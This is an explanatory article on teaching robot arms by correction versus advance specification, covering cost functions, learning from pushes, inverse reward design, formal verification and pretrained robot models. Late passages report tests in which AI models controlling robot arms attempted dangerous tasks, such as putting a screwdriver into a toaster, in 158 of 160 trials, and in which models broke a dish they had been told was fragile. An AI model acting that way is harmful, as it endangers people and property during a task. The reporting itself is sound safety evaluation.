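# Teaching Robots by Correction or Specifying Their Tasks in Advance

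## The choice between specifying a task and correcting the robot

Task specification and human correction are two ways to get a robot to do a job the way people want. A *specification* is a description of the task that someone writes before the robot acts, such as a program, a formula, a set of logical rules or a written instruction. A *correction* is any human input that changes the robot's behavior during an attempt or just after it, such as a push on the arm, a spoken "lower", or a few seconds of remote control.

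A robot arm that welds the same seam on the same car body all day can run on specification alone, because the engineers who install it control nearly everything around it and can write down nearly everything that matters. A robot in a kitchen or a hospital corridor meets objects and people its engineers did not plan for, so its specification will have gaps. Whoever deploys such a robot has to decide how much to specify in advance and how much to leave to correction by the people around it.

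### A mug, a table and a laptop

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues tested a robot arm on tasks much like carrying a full mug of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. With its initial settings, the arm tilted the cup, carried it so high that it would break if dropped, or moved it directly over the laptop.

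The arm could take many paths to the far side, and its software can choose among them with a *cost function*, a formula that scores each possible motion, where lower is better. The formula takes *features*, which are measurable aspects of a motion such as its length or its height above the table, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the direct path is 0.8 metres long and spends two seconds above the laptop, while a detour is 1.1 metres long and never crosses it. If length is the only feature with a weight, at 1 per metre, the direct path scores 0.8 and the detour 1.1, so the arm carries the coffee over the keyboard. If each second above the laptop also has a weight of 0.5, the direct path scores 1.8 and the arm takes the detour, as it would with any laptop weight above 0.15. Both versions of the cost function are meant to capture the same *objective*, which is to get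 the coffee across without wrecking anything.

Many newer robots don't compute such a score. They run a *policy*, a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. A policy has no laptop weight that an engineer could look up and raise. Its behavior near a laptop comes from its training examples, which are often *demonstrations*, complete examples of the task that a person records, usually by steering the arm, before the robot tries it. If such a robot heads for the laptop, the person watching can make a *takeover*, a correction in which they take control of the arm, often remotely, steer it away from the laptop and hand control back.

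### From a full specification to almost none

Engineers and users have at least six ways to tell a robot about the mug. They differ mainly in who supplies the information and when.

| Form | In the mug task | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | A list of arm positions from pick-up to coaster | A programmer | Before deployment |
| Cost function | Weights on path length, height, tilt and time above the laptop | An engineer | Before deployment |
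| Logical rules | "Never hold the mug above the laptop" | An engineer, perhaps with a safety officer | Before deployment |
| Instruction | "Put the mug on the coaster" | The user | At the start of each task |
| Demonstrations | Fifty recorded trips round the laptop | A person who steers the arm | Before the robot's first attempt |
| Corrections | A push away from the laptop, a spoken "lower", a takeover | Whoever is watching | During an attempt or just after it |

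Logical rules differ a little from the other items in this list because they forbid some motions without choosing among the rest, so an engineer normally pairs them with a cost function or a policy. The instruction is short because it relies on earlier training, which must already have linked its words to mugs and coasters. It omits the laptop unless the speaker thinks to mention it. Demonstrations contain a lot of detail that nobody had to put into words, but only for situations that somebody recorded.

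*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most of these forms as choices that a person makes from a set of options. The robot can then work out which objectives would make each choice sensible. For example, someone who hits the off switch as the mug nears the laptop has chosen "the motion so far, then standing still" over "the motion the arm was about to make". On this view, even a cost function is only evidence of what the engineer wants, because the engineer chose it from the formulas they might have written. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds on this framework and treats a correction as a better path than the one the robot took.

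Jeon and colleagues also use a small grid with a rug and a goal square to show that a correction leaves out information about the goal. A demonstration shows that reaching the goal is good, since the person could have walked somewhere else, but a correction does not, because every corrected path ends in the same place as the original. Similarly, a push can teach the arm to go round the laptop, but under this model it cannot teach the arm that the mug belongs on the coaster, so somebody has to specify the destination some other way.

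### From disturbance to information

For a long time a push on a robot arm carried no information at all, as far as its software was concerned. Engineers wanted arms to yield when people touch them, for safety, and the usual means is *impedance control*. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work by Bajcsy and colleagues, compares an arm under this control to a spring. In a simplified form, the controller computes the torque $u$ at the joints as

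$$u = K(q_{\text{plan}} - q) + B(\dot q_{\text{plan}} - \dot q)$$

where $q$ is the joints' present position, $q_{\text{plan}}$ is the position that the plan calls for at that moment, and the dots mark speeds. $K$ sets how stiff the spring is and $B$ how strongly it damps the motion. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the gap between $q_{\text{plan}}$ and $q$ grows and the arm resists gently. When they let go, the same term pulls it back. Nothing in the formula alters $q_{\text{plan}}$, so the arm returns to its path over the keyboard, and the person has to keep pushing until the mug is down. Shared control, in which person and robot trade the lead, has the same limit, as *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out: the user can bend the motion for a while without changing what the robot does later.

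Bajcsy and colleagues started from the thought that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. If so, the planned motion was mistaken, and probably so were the weights that produced it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, make the longer argument and pin the difference down to one quantity, the probability of a particular push given what the person wants. Treating pushes as disturbances means making that probability the same for every push, whatever the person wants. No push can then favour one objective over another, and no amount of pushing teaches the arm anything. Treating pushes as information means supposing that people tend to push in ways that improve the motion as they see it:

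$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\; u_r + u_h;\; \theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights that the person has in mind, $x$ is the state of the arm, and $u_r$ and $u_h$ are the robot's torque and the person's. $Q$ is the total reward (cost with its sign reversed) if the push happens now and the robot behaves as the person wants from then on. A sideways push near the laptop is more likely to come from someone who cares about the laptop than from someone who doesn't. So after the push, the robot can raise the laptop's weight and replan the rest of the path, and the person can let go.

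The 2017 experiment compared the two treatments on one arm. Both versions tracked their plans by impedance control, and the only difference was that the learning version updated its weights and replanned. Ten people corrected both versions on the three tasks (tilted cup, cup too high, cup over the laptop), twice each, during 15-second motions. With the learning version, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the motion came closer to the intended one, all at p < 0.0001. They rated how well the robot had understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 on average for the learning version and 1.7 for the other, but they did not find the learning version easier to predict (4.7 against 4.9).

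This is good evidence for a fairly narrow point. The researchers chose the correct motion and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the participants weren't teaching their own preferences, and all ten had technical backgrounds. More important, the cost function had only two features, the arm's speed and whichever aspect of the motion was wrong in that task. In the laptop task, someone had already included distance from the laptop as a feature, so the pushes only had to determine how much it mattered. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The set of objectives a robot can consider is its *hypothesis space*, and an arm without a laptop feature would have no suitable objective in that space to connect the same push to.

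### Why robots now start from a pretrained policy

Someone adapting a robot in 2026 is less likely to start from a hand-built formula than from a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the type to RT-2, a 2023 model. Its developers took a network trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on recordings of robots, with the robots' movements written as text. Before that, researchers typically trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller.

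A pretrained model is appealing for the mug task because most of what the task requires, such as finding the handle, closing the gripper and moving smoothly, has little to do with the particular mug or table. The model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned these skills from about 10,000 hours of robot data, more than a café would collect for itself. *APT* (2026) describes such models as a dominant paradigm for generalist robot policies, and *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) reports that robotic systems increasingly rely on large pretrained policies, though many factory arms still run fixed programs.

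The general model contains little about any particular site, so developers adapt it. According to Kadam and Parsa, the default method is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the robot being adapted. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries to adapt the model using one video of a person doing the task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which opened the company's models to outside developers in October, describes one customer after another collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to choose what data to collect next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had its robot deburring spacers for its own assembly.

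Google DeepMind's latest model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced on 10 November, also went through further training. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that humanoid robots running the model sorted loose parts into trays on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. After a few weeks of extra training, they succeeded 96% of the time, which is impressive but still means that about one attempt in 25 failed.

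Pretraining may also shrink the explicit specification to one sentence, such as "put the mug on the coaster", while most of the behaviour comes from training data that nobody wrote as a specification. An engineer can read a cost function and notice that it has no laptop term, but nobody can read a network of several billion parameters that way, and people may learn how the robot behaves around laptops only by watching it.

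### The claim for corrections, and what they cost

The argument for corrections is that they let people deploy a robot without completely specifying its task. The engineer need not foresee the laptop, because someone will be there to push the arm away from it, and the robot will keep the mug clear from then on. But people still supply part of the specification in advance. In the 2017 experiment they had already fixed the destination and the list of features, and a pretrained policy has been trained on thousands of hours of other people's demonstrations.

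That weaker claim has real support. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model on demonstrations, ran it on the job, and then trained it on its own attempts together with takeovers by experts. The resulting robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Takeovers were one of several parts of the method, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed.

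Correction also has three drawbacks. The most visible is the *correction burden*, the human time and effort spent watching the robot, deciding when to step in, and correcting it. Watching time is easy to overlook, but a person who pushes the arm for two seconds during a 15-second trip has given up all 15 seconds. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which presents a system that learns while a person monitors it and intervenes, leaves the mental burden of monitoring and teleoperating to later work. The robot may also need many corrections. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) write that the usual way of retraining a policy on takeovers requires tens to hundreds of interactions, after which the policy may still fail in situations unlike the ones where people corrected it.

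Another drawback of correction is that the robot may act unsafely before the person can intervene. If the mug is 25 centimetres from the laptop and moving at half a metre per second, the person has half a second to notice and act, and updating the robot afterwards won't undo a spill. Bahety and colleagues' method requires the robot to misbehave first, since it learns what to avoid from the steps just before each takeover. Engineers can add a *safety filter*, which overrides any action that would break a preset limit, but someone has to specify that limit in advance.

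The remaining problem is that the robot can infer the wrong thing from a few corrections. People push imprecisely. Someone who presses the arm down to bring the mug nearer the table may also tip the mug, and a robot that treats the whole push as intended will learn to carry it low and tilted. Losey and colleagues call this "unintended learning". Even a precise correction can have several explanations. A person who steers the mug around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, keep the arm away from their own hands, or may simply prefer that side of the table. The same motion fits all three, but they would call for different motions if somebody moved the laptop.

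Bahety and colleagues ask the person to say why they took over from the robot, then test each candidate explanation against every recorded takeover of that kind. After one correction about a coffee machine's steam handle, their system kept a simulated arm off the handle in all ten new scenes they tried. They caution that an explanation can pass their tests and still miss what the person meant.

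## Deciding what to fix before deployment

The usual argument against specifying everything in advance is that there are too many cases. Suppose eight yes-or-no circumstances affect how the arm should carry the mug, such as whether the mug is full, whether a laptop is on the table and whether someone is reaching across. If they vary independently, they combine into 2⁸ = 256 cases, which an engineer spending a minute on each could finish in an afternoon. Twenty circumstances make 1,048,576 cases, which would take more than eight years of full-time work at the same pace. Correction requires work only for cases that come up. An arm that makes 10,000 trips a year can meet at most 10,000 cases, under 1% of the total, and probably far fewer, because most trips resemble earlier ones.

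Twenty yes-or-no circumstances do produce about a million cases, but that is a problem only for a specification that lists every case separately, and engineers rarely write those. The rule "never hold a full mug above a laptop" mentions two circumstances and applies wherever both hold, a quarter of the total, or 262,144 cases. A cost function with one weight per circumstance needs 20 numbers. If circumstances interact, say because a laptop matters less when the mug has a lid, the engineer may need another weight for each of the 190 pairs, which is tedious but far fewer than a million.

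Corrections also take more work than their number suggests, because somebody has to be watching when the case comes up, and a correction on one trip helps on the next only if the robot generalises from it. A robot that learned each of the million cases separately would need a million corrections. Both approaches therefore rely on generalising, and the choice between them depends on whether the engineer's rule or the robot's inference from a push carries over better to new cases.

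The 20 circumstances are still only the ones somebody wrote down, and a robot can encounter others. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects examples from robot companies. A walking robot from Fauna Robotics could handle almost every floor, but a high-friction textured carpet tripped it. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real people didn't, which had a large effect on how well the company's algorithms performed. Testing combinations of the expected circumstances would have missed both problems, because the carpet was not among them and the simulation was wrong about how people walk.

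### What a stated cost function is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that encounters lava. An engineer wants the robot to drive quickly to a target, using dirt paths where it can and keeping off the grass. She trains a perception system to recognise those terrains, then uses its output in a reward function, which the robot tries to maximise. After deployment the robot comes to lava. Nothing like it was in the training data, so the terrain reading is meaningless, the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. The reward function was good for every place the engineer had in mind, and she would have penalised lava if she had thought of it.

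Like Jeon and colleagues, they treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and they interpret it in the light of the environments that the designer was thinking about. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in those environments, by the designer's own standards:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

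Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the set she would really want, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind. $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the behavior that her weights produce there, such as how much grass and dirt the robot crosses. $\beta$ expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this round into a probability for each candidate $w$:

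$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice might have written, so that a candidate isn't judged more likely just because it scores every behavior highly. The sum is too big to compute exactly. In one approximation, the robot computes how it would behave under Alice's reward in $\tilde M$, then learns from that behavior as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

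There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z$, so it affects neither. If the robot's prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as before, although it has learned a good deal about grass.

The same thing happens with the mug if an engineer chose the weights while the table was empty. Suppose the robot considers laptop weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 per second equally likely. The direct path's total penalty is then 0.8, 1.8 or 2.8, averaging 1.8, and the detour's is still 1.1, so the arm takes the detour. An arm that took the engineer's formula literally would use a laptop weight of 0 and carry the coffee over the keyboard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning, which counts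 bad possibilities more heavily than averaging does. In small grid worlds with lava, their robot did substantially better than one that took its reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava feature and the robot had to reason from raw observations.

This kind of caution can cause needless detours. The arm has learned only that the engineer's weights are no guide to laptops. They are no guide to newspapers either, so it may also route the coffee around a newspaper. Here too, the arm's hypothesis space implicitly specifies part of the task.

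Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the designer may also be wrong about the robot. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has them mixed up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for a method like inverse reward design to find.

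The example is a little artificial because the robot acts only once and is rewarded for the press itself. A reward for arriving in the safe state would have still worked despite the mix-up. But the practical lesson is useful, and Mechergui and Sreedharan draw a version of it. Expectations about which states to reach and which to avoid carry over from the supervisor's mistaken picture to the real robot. People therefore specify tasks more reliably when they describe outcomes than when they describe the actions they think will produce them.

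### Repairing the cost function one failure at a time

In practice, designers revise a cost function repeatedly. He and Dragan (2021) describe the usual routine in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The designer picks some representative environments and tunes the weights until the robot behaves well in all of them. When further testing turns up an environment where it behaves badly, the designer adds that one to the set and tunes again. For a complicated system such as a self-driving car, this may continue long after deployment. On this description, specification and correction are less distinct than they seem, since an engineer who raises the laptop's weight in the cost function after a near miss is also responding to something the robot did.

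He and Dragan's idea is to bring the failures forward. The robot keeps a probability for each candidate reward, as in inverse reward design, and proposes the test environment $M$ that should reduce its uncertainty most:

$$f(M) = H[w \mid \text{evidence so far}] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{evidence so far and the designer's reward for } M]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With three equally likely laptop weights, the arm starts with about 1.6 bits of entropy. Another test on an empty table would leave that unchanged. On a table with a laptop, the designer will make the arm go straight across if the true weight is 0 and around the laptop if it is 0.5 or 1. Learning which path the designer chooses removes about 0.9 bits on average, so the arm proposes the table with the laptop.

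He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane past obstacles and other vehicles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, their method found harder test scenes and sped up the design. But it can propose only scenes that its simulator supports. They say it works best when the development scenes include everything the robot will meet in use, but an engineer who could guarantee that would already have solved much of the problem. The method would help an engineer whose simulator includes a laptop but who never thought to put it between the arm and the coaster, though it would not help with Fauna's carpet.

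### Instructions that contain too much or too little

Most people who use a robot will tell it what to do or build a list of steps on a screen, rather than write a cost function. These two methods tend to fail in opposite ways.

People list more steps than the robot needs. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, asked 61 online participants to give a hospital robot a delivery task, first in their own words and then as a sequence of steps from a menu. Their software then removed every step that the robot's planner could work out for itself. For example, a robot delivering ibuprofen to a doctor has to pick up the ibuprofen and find the doctor, so people don't need to list those steps. Removing such steps cut the programs roughly in half, from 9.5 steps to 4.5 on average among participants who were given two goals, and from 5.9 to 3.1 among those who chose their own.

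The extra steps cause problems when something moves. If a nurse programs the robot to fetch the medicine, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient, the robot will go to room 1201 even if the patient is standing in the hallway. When Li and Porfirio moved the objects in the simulated hospital, the first group's original programs led to plans of 25.1 steps, against 19.6 for the shortened ones. The gap was smaller for people who chose their own tasks (11.5 against 10.4), and no real robot carried out these computed plans. Long programs could also be incomplete. After the software's cuts, 7 of the 28 programs it checked against the two set goals still missed at least one.

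Some extra steps are preferences rather than mistakes, though, and a planner that deletes them would override what the person wants. Among participants with their own tasks, 40% put back at least one step that the software had removed. One explained, "I am very specific because if I'm not, people often mess up", and added that the procedure mattered more than the result.

Spoken instructions usually leave out information the robot needs, and the robot has to notice the gap. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether six vision-language models (general models that take images and text) notice such problems. They paired 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, and the models had to plan a response to each. Some instructions mention an object that isn't there. Others fit several objects ("move the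 wooden block" in front of a row of blocks), depend on a preference the user hasn't stated ("hand me my favorite drink") or ask for the impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, Google's model for planning robot tasks, held back on 16.5%. Across all six, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. In the mug task, the arm would sometimes hold back if there were no mug, but would usually take one if there were three. Yeke and colleagues sorted the failures of another model, GPT 5.4, and found that the largest group was arbitrary choices among plausible targets. Having the model reason for longer made matters worse.

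When the researchers told Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 that holding back was acceptable and gave it an example of each kind, its score on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. So the model's default behavior was a large part of the problem, and whoever deploys such a model can change it with a few lines of prompt. But every instruction in this benchmark deserves a question, so a robot that questioned everything would score 100%. The scores therefore don't show whether the model used good judgment or was cautious about everything, and a robot that asked for confirmation before every cup of coffee would soon annoy its users.

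### Asking before the task starts

A good question gives the robot information that the specification left out, before anything goes wrong and without anyone watching. Asking is therefore a third option, beside specifying the task in advance and correcting the robot during it. Inverse reward design also suggests this option, since an arm that is unsure about the laptop's weight can ask instead of taking the detour.

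In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) trace how robots have learned to ask clarifying questions. Early systems asked whenever several objects matched the user's words, and later ones chose the question that best separated the candidates. KnowNo used a calibrated measure of the planner's uncertainty to decide when to ask, and CLARA first sorted commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. Liu and Yang add that robots should find some missing information themselves. For example, a robot should move its camera if the label on a medicine box faces away from it, but it has to ask if two boxes are in plain view and the user hasn't said which one they want.

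One study tested a robot arm with a camera on its wrist in nine tabletop scenes, comparing a method that moved the camera with one that guessed and two that asked questions from a fixed viewpoint. In the seven scenes where the wanted object was in view from the start, both asking methods reached the right object. In three of those, the robot that moved its camera could see what the other two had to ask the person. In the other two scenes the object was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. With one trial per method in each scene, the results show that the distinction between looking and asking matters, but not how often.

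A robot can only ask about the gaps it detects, however well it words its questions. It can easily ask "Which coaster?" when two coasters are in view, but to ask "Do you mind if I pass over the laptop?" it needs some reason to think the laptop matters.

### What an engineer can check before anything moves

The great advantage of a specification is that people can examine it, and sometimes prove things about it, while the robot is still switched off. *Temporal logic* is the usual language for this. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey its use with learned robot policies. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic, chiefly "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until". A rule for the mug could be:

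$$\Box\big((\text{held} \wedge \text{full}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{above}\big)\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\text{delivered}$$

The specification requires that the arm never hold a full mug above the laptop and that the mug be on the coaster at some moment. It needs both conditions, because an arm that never moves satisfies the first, and an arm that carries the mug straight over the keyboard to the coaster satisfies the second.

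"Eventually" contains no deadline, so an arm that delivers the coffee next Tuesday also complies. *Signal temporal logic* deals with this by adding time limits and measured quantities. If $d$ is the horizontal distance in metres between mug and laptop, the engineer can write

$$\Box_{[0,15]}\,(d \geq 0.10)$$

to require at least 10 centimetres throughout a 15-second trip. The formula also gives a score, called robustness, which in this case is the smallest value of $d$ during the trip minus 0.10. A trip that comes within 14 centimetres scores +0.04 and one that comes within 7 scores −0.03. An engineer can then see how nearly a trip broke the rule as well as whether it did.

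The strongest check is *model checking*. The engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and software explores every possible run. It either confirms that the rule always holds or produces a run that breaks it. If the engineer divides the table into 200 squares, the mug and the laptop can each be in any square, and the mug can be full or empty, there are 80,000 states, few enough for a computer to check them all. This further weakens the counting argument, because no person has to consider the cases one by one. But each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the total, and 20 more would bring it to about 84 billion, a problem practitioners call state explosion.

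Manganaris and colleagues report that engineers have used formal methods successfully on robots without learned components, such as those that run planning algorithms or controllers from control theory. Policies built from deep neural networks are much harder to analyse, and the researchers describe verifying them as work in progress. A weaker alternative is falsification, where software searches for a situation in which the policy breaks a rule. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none does not prove that the policy always follows the rule. Somebody deploying a vision-language-action model in 2026 should therefore expect to prove properties only of the safeguards around the policy, such as a safety filter that enforces the 10-centimetre limit, and to rely on tests for the policy itself.

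A proof that the robot obeys a rule covers only the rule and the model that the engineer wrote down. On the real arm, software has to work out from camera images what the arm is above. If it mistakes a closed laptop for a placemat, the arm can break the rule without the software detecting a violation. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* that writing a correct formal specification takes domain knowledge, which the person who wants coffee is unlikely to have.

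### How much general models now fill in

A large model can supply details that a person leaves out of a request. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and told it to explore a kitchen it had not seen before. The model chose where to look and used camera and laser data to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which served as its memory. A person then said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and asked the robot to throw out a bad carton, without saying where the medicine was. The model found the right drawer in its stored images, and the robot opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine and disposed of the carton with its left.

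The team did fix a library of five skills in advance: navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer. The model selects which skill to use and what to use it on, and ordinary software works out the movements. The library specifies everything the robot can do, so the robot can't do a kitchen task that needs a sixth skill until somebody writes one.

Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* lists the limitations. The team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still between actions while the model, which runs in the cloud, works out the next one. Its finger motors overheat in long sessions, and building the simulated kitchen takes time and money. Most of the videos are sped up, in places by up to 14 times. Huh and colleagues don't report how often the robot fails, so this is evidence that a general model can fill in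 such details, but there is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

When a specification leaves details out, a model's mistakes in filling them in matter most for hazards, and test results there are poor. Robocurve, a company that tests robot intelligence, asked models controlling two robot arms to do tasks that a safe robot should refuse, such as pushing a screwdriver into a toaster or lowering a power bank into a pot of water. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll, which Fable always refused. Because the instructions named the dangerous act, the test is weaker evidence of whether a model would keep coffee away from a keyboard without being told, but the results still give little reason to leave hazards unstated.

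Stating them in words isn't enough either. In late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid, and in a side experiment it told them that a dish was fragile. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best overall score. Grasping was a persistent weakness in the main test, so clumsiness may have caused some of the breakages. Either way, a sentence in the prompt influences what the model attempts but doesn't limit what the hand does.

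### Sorting the requirements

The evidence supports fixing a requirement before deploying the arm if getting it wrong is hazardous, it holds for every user and site, and an engineer can state it precisely enough to check. It supports leaving people's preferences and the details of a particular room to correction, and having the robot ask when it can list the options but only the user can choose between them.

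| Requirement | Hazardous if wrong? | Same everywhere? | Easy to state? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full mug clear of laptops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule fixed in advance |
| Slow down near people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule fixed in advance, which the law may require anyway |
| Use the right coaster | No | No | Yes | Question before the trip |
| Carry the mug at a comfortable height | Rarely | No | No | Correction |
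| Pass on the convenient side of the table | No | No | Not for long, since it changes | Correction |

Watanabe and colleagues have built a system along these lines for planning at the level of whole tasks. In one example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish without touching a coral reef. The engineer writes the reef rule by hand, and the robot learns the rest by generalising from sequences recorded on earlier missions. Generalising could easily allow a sequence that crosses the reef, so the algorithm enforces the rule throughout the learning, and the resulting task description never permits one.

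Some requirements don't fit neatly into one category. A computer server under one café table is a hazard that is easy to describe but exists at only one site. The installer should add a local rule for it on the first day, because a correction would come only after the first spill. The difficult requirements are both hazardous and hard to state, such as keeping hot coffee away from a child who might grab at it. An engineer can't define "might grab", but can define "a person within one metre" and have the arm stop. The arm will also stop for adults who are only walking past, which is a nuisance, but if the robot had to learn this requirement through correction, a child could be burned before anyone corrected it.

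## Learning what a person wants from a correction

A comfortable height for carrying a mug is hard to state in advance and rarely dangerous to get wrong, so a robot arm can reasonably learn it from its user. When the mug travels too high, the user presses the arm down. The press lasts about a second and occurs at one point on the path, but the arm has to work out from it a change to its cost function that holds for the rest of the trip, and ideally for the next trip too. A robot that runs a neural policy has no such function to change, so engineers retrain the policy on the corrections instead.

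### From a push to new weights

The arm that Bajcsy and colleagues built starts with the path that has the lowest cost under its current weights. When someone pushes, it estimates the path that the person would have preferred by bending the planned one:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned path and $\xi_H$ is the corrected one. $U_H$ holds the person's push at the current moment and zeros for every other moment, and $\mu$ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path. The matrix $A$ ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly. For example, on a path of five points with fixed ends, a push that lowers the middle point by 4 centimetres lowers the points on either side of it by 2 centimetres each, using the matrix from Losey and colleagues.

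The arm then totals each feature along both paths and moves the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_R) - \Phi(\xi_H)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the list of feature totals and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the corrected path has a lower total for a feature than the planned path, that feature's cost weight increases. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for a reward instead of a cost, so they subtract the totals in the opposite order.) The arm replans with the new weights and repeats the procedure at each time step while the push lasts.

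Suppose the mug's cost function has weights of 0.2 for height, 0.5 for closeness to the laptop, and a fixed 1 for path length. The person presses the arm down, which also nudges it slightly towards the laptop. The step size is 0.1.

| | Planned path | Corrected path |
|---|---|---|
| Length in metres | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Height total | 6 | 4 |
| Laptop closeness total | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cost with the old weights (0.2, 0.5) | 2.50 | 2.55 |
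| Cost with the new weights (0.4, 0.45) | 3.65 | 3.28 |

The height weight rises by 0.1 × (6 − 4) to 0.4, and the corrected path now ranks above the planned one, as the person wanted. But the laptop weight also changes by 0.1 × (1 − 1.5), from 0.5 to 0.45. The person meant only to lower the mug, but the arm will now give the laptop slightly less weight when it plans a path. Ten pushes with the same sideways slip would bring that weight to zero.

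The rule looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from two assumptions. One is that people tend to push towards paths that cost less by their own standards, without pushing harder than they need to. The other is that the starting weights $\theta_0$ are roughly right, with errors that follow a bell curve of variance $\alpha$. After a series of pushes, the most probable weights are approximately those that maximise

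$$\sum_{\tau} \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_R^{\tau}) - \Phi(\xi_H^{\tau})\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The sum favours weights that give the corrected paths a lower cost, and the last term penalises distance from the starting weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha \sum_\tau (\Phi(\xi_R^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_H^\tau))$, which is the update rule applied once for each push. An engineer who trusts the starting weights less should therefore choose a larger step size.

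The derivation takes shortcuts, such as keeping only the most probable set of weights, so that the arm can respond within a fraction of a second. In a small simulation, Losey and colleagues compared this fast rule with a slower calculation that kept a probability for each possible objective. The fast rule's regret, meaning how far the result fell short of what the person wanted, was 0.62 on a normalised scale, against 0.55 for the slower one. Both did much better than an arm that learned nothing.

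An engineer could instead have the arm keep the bent path without updating its weights. Losey and colleagues simulated that too, with a person who wanted the arm to keep coffee away from a laptop. The arm that updated its weights went around the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the arm that only bent its path needed more pushes because each one fixed a short stretch. Updated weights also carry over within a task, so if someone pushes the arm lower over one table, it will move lower over the next.

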